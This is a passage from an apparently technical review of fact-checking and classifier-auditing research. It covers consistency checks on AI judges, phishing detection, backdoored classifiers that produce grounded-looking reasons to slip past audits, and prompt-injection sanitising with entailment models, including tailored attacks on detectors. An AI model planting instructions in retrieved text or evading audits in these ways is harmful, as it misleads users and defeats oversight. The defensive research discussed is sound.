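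Jenkins and Cardei's coverage guarantee does not extend to the verdict. In a small test with live search, their system sometimes returned a verdict even though the search had missed the relevant evidence, because an irrelevant passage had scored highly. The main experiments started with labelled passages for each claim, so they didn't test whether a search for the rival label would find good evidence.

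Adding the rival's evidence can push out evidence the system already had. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses the example "The founder of Acme was born in France." Verifying it takes three passages: one naming the founder, one naming the town of birth and one placing that town in France. If the system reselects its passages whenever new results arrive, a new passage can displace one of the three. Reserving space for each side reduces this risk.

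Strong evidence on both sides can also mean that a post is true but misleading. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes fact-checking prompts that include a "conflicting" verdict for claims that are literally true but leave out important context. Language models use this verdict less often than they should. A system that forces every conflict into "supported" or "contradicted" would make the same mistake because it has no such verdict.

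### VERDI and consistent mistakes

Some systems look for contradictions within a model's reasoning instead of comparing its decision with evidence. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) does this to estimate when a language model acting as a judge is wrong. The judge reads a claim and some evidence, writes out its analysis step by step, and gives a verdict.

VERDI's main consistency signal, step-verdict alignment, is the share of steps with a conclusion that agree with the final verdict:

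alignment = steps that agree with the verdict / steps that reach a conclusion

If four steps find support for a claim and one doesn't, a verdict of "supported" has an alignment of 0.8, and "not supported" has 0.2. Low alignment doesn't always mean the verdict is wrong. If a text makes three statements and one is invented, a strict judge should reject the text, even though two of the three steps favour it. VERDI therefore combines alignment with other features, including how evenly the evidence is split, whether the judge's quotations appear in the source, and how often the analysis contains words such as "not" or "however".

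When GPT-4.1-mini judged 500 FEVER claims, 59% of its errors had an alignment of at least 0.8. In these cases, the judge had misread the evidence or misjudged a borderline case, and its steps were consistent with its wrong verdict, so a consistency check can't detect the mistake.

The entailment model can detect other errors that the classifier's own confidence does not reveal. On the same dataset, 95% of the errors had a token probability above 0.999, so the classifier's confidence gave almost no warning. Qi and colleagues report that low alignment identified 43% of errors. The 43% and the 59% add up to more than 100%, so they must use different cut-offs or different groups of errors.

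The 43% probably overstates how useful alignment was on FEVER, because it is reported without a false alarm rate. Used alone, alignment had an AUROC of 0.529 there, barely better than guessing. The full set of features reached 0.737, and the best single feature, the number of negative words, reached 0.718. Alignment worked better when the judge checked statements about job applicants against their résumés, where it averaged 0.925 for right verdicts and 0.685 for wrong ones.

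VERDI tests whether a judge's conclusions agree with each other, while an entailment check on a classifier's decision tests whether a separate text supports that decision. One version of VERDI uses a small entailment model, but it compares the judge's steps with the judge's verdict. If the judge misreads "mpox rarely spreads through the air" as "mpox spreads through the air", every later step can be consistent with that mistake. An entailment model that receives the original sentence might catch it.

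Qi and colleagues write that no signal computed after the fact could detect the consistent errors. This is true of signals that use only the judge's reasoning, but it seems too strong as a general claim, since a second model could read the evidence again. Neither kind of check helps if the evidence is false.

### An adversary who writes the input

The error rates in earlier examples apply to posts whose authors weren't trying to defeat the system. Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of false posts and the check passes 20% of those, so 2% get through. An author who can submit 50 versions, each with an independent 2% chance, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real versions resemble each other, so the chance is probably lower, but the author can also learn from each rejection.

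The adversary's control over the evidence depends on its source. If the premise is the post itself, one misleading passage may fool both models. A health agency's page is outside the adversary's control. An open web search falls between the two, since the adversary may have written some of the pages it returns. Limiting the search to trusted publishers is probably the most useful protection, though it leaves more posts without evidence.

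Recent work on phishing detection shows that outside evidence is useful, but that a shift can still badly damage a defence. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several detectors on old public email, aiming to flag 1% of legitimate messages. When they ran the detectors on a 2025 collection, those trained on both phishing and legitimate mail flagged 20% to 23% of the legitimate messages. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100.

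The trained detectors still ranked phishing above legitimate mail well, but their old thresholds were wrong. CyberCane avoids part of this problem by scoring an email on its similarity to known phishing messages and on some fixed rules, so legitimate mail affects only the threshold. With the same older email, CyberCane flagged 5.4% of legitimate messages and caught 86.4% of phishing, while the trained detectors caught at least 98%.

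CyberCane's false alarm rate depended on the legitimate mail used to set its threshold. The rate was 1.4% with a broad collection and 26.9% with the archive of a single academic mailing list. A large language model with no training on the task did better than CyberCane's main result, flagging 0.2% of legitimate messages and catching 83.7% of phishing, but it took much longer and had to be given the text of each email.

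CyberCane scored each email as a whole, so adding harmless text to phishing messages weakened it. When the added text was as long as the original, the share of phishing it caught fell from 86.4% to 51.7%. A version that also scores each part separately caught 71.7% of the padded messages and halved the false alarms on ordinary mail, though it caught a slightly smaller share of unpadded phishing. Hakim and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to target the collection of known phishing messages.

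In one CyberCane test, a language model reviewed the suspicious emails, and the system raised an alert only if both the model and the original detection method flagged the message. False alarm rates were still 2.7% to 4.7%, above the 2% target, because both methods flagged some of the same legitimate emails. CyberCane contains no entailment model, but an entailment check is limited in the same way when it makes the same mistakes as the classifier.

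CyberCane's explanations can't affect its decisions because a language model writes them after the system has fixed the verdict. A checker then compares each statement with stored records, such as which rules applied and which known messages were similar. In one test, the checker rejected all 30 deliberately wrong explanations and accepted all nine faithful ones. An entailment check could use the same safeguard by recording the passages and scores that determined its verdict and treating any written explanation as separate.

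### Auditing a classifier through its own quotations

An adversary may also have tampered with the classifier through a backdoor attack, altering its training so that a hidden signal in the text produces a chosen label while the classifier otherwise behaves normally. When researchers plant the signal themselves, they know what caused the decision, which makes these attacks a useful test of explanations.

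Liu and Zou ask the classifier for a short summary of its reasons and measure how much of the summary's wording comes from the input. They flag a decision if the overlap is unusually low compared with 256 clean examples. This works when the attacker changed only the label, because the classifier often can't produce a well-grounded reason for the new label. In 39 of 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack, fewer than 10% of the attacks got past the audit. In the remaining combination, half did. The audit flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs.

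The results were much worse when the attacker had also trained the classifier to give reasons that looked well grounded. With false alarms on clean inputs limited to 10%, 69% to 92% of these attacks got past the first audit. Liu and Zou then added a stricter audit that requires exact quotations from the classifier, re-runs it on the quotations alone and on the text without them, and compares the labels it gives to different parts of the text. Between 46% and 63% of the attacks still got through. At least 43% got through even when the limit on false alarms was raised to 20%.

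The stricter audit still relies on the tampered classifier to judge its own quotations. A separate entailment model would remove that weakness, though Liu and Zou didn't test one. The classifier would still choose the quotations, and a genuine quotation can support the label even when the hidden signal caused the classifier to assign it. This is another reason to search for evidence separately.

### Whether an entailment model is safer

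Text from the web can contain instructions aimed at any language model that reads it, a problem known as prompt injection. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) use an entailment model to remove such instructions before a language model processes the text. They argue that an entailment model can't carry out the instructions it reads, because it only returns scores.

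The SONAR system splits the retrieved text into sentences and compares each one with the user's request. It removes sentences that conflict with the request much more than the rest of the document does, or that read like commands, along with closely related neighbours.

In tests on four kinds of task from one benchmark, SONAR lowered the attack success rate for emails, questions and summaries from between 26% and 33% to at most 2%. For computer code, the rate fell from 83% to 15%, which is still high. SONAR has trouble with code because code doesn't consist of ordinary sentences. When there was no attack, SONAR lowered the language models' scores by an average of 4.3 percentage points, partly because it always removes at least one sentence. In an entailment check, the removed sentence could be the one needed to decide whether the claim is supported.

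Attacks tailored to SONAR also succeeded at most 2.4% of the time, while a tailored attack got past a detector built on a language model 96.5% of the time. This supports the argument for entailment models, but the main tailored attack on SONAR targeted only one of its several scores. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might succeed. In another of their tests, the attacker's instructions almost never got through, but the language model's score on its proper task fell from at least 0.82 to below 0.70. An adversary may therefore be able to ruin useful evidence without taking control of the model.

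An adversary can get a false health post past an entailment model by making the model return the wrong score. The shortcuts described earlier, such as treating shared words as support, provide ways to do this. Many entailment models are also public, so an adversary can test wording on a copy without the platform noticing. The harm is still more limited than with a language model that can send messages or change files, which could do serious damage if it obeyed a planted instruction. An entailment model can't follow instructions, so the worst it can do is return wrong scores.

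Filtering instructions out of the evidence doesn't remove false claims. A planted page that says "Antibiotics cure mpox" contains no command, and an entailment model would correctly find that the page supports that claim. The protection against planted instructions disappears if a language model writes the search queries, rewrites the evidence or selects the quotations, because a planted instruction can affect any of those steps before the entailment model receives its premise.

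Where hostile posts are likely, designers can limit what an adversary gains by letting the check lower the classifier's confidence but not raise it, unless the supporting evidence comes from a trusted publisher. An adversary who fooled the entailment model into finding support would then only avoid a flag. The adversary could still plant contradictions to get true posts flagged, so posts flagged because of an untrusted page should go to a moderator instead of being removed automatically.
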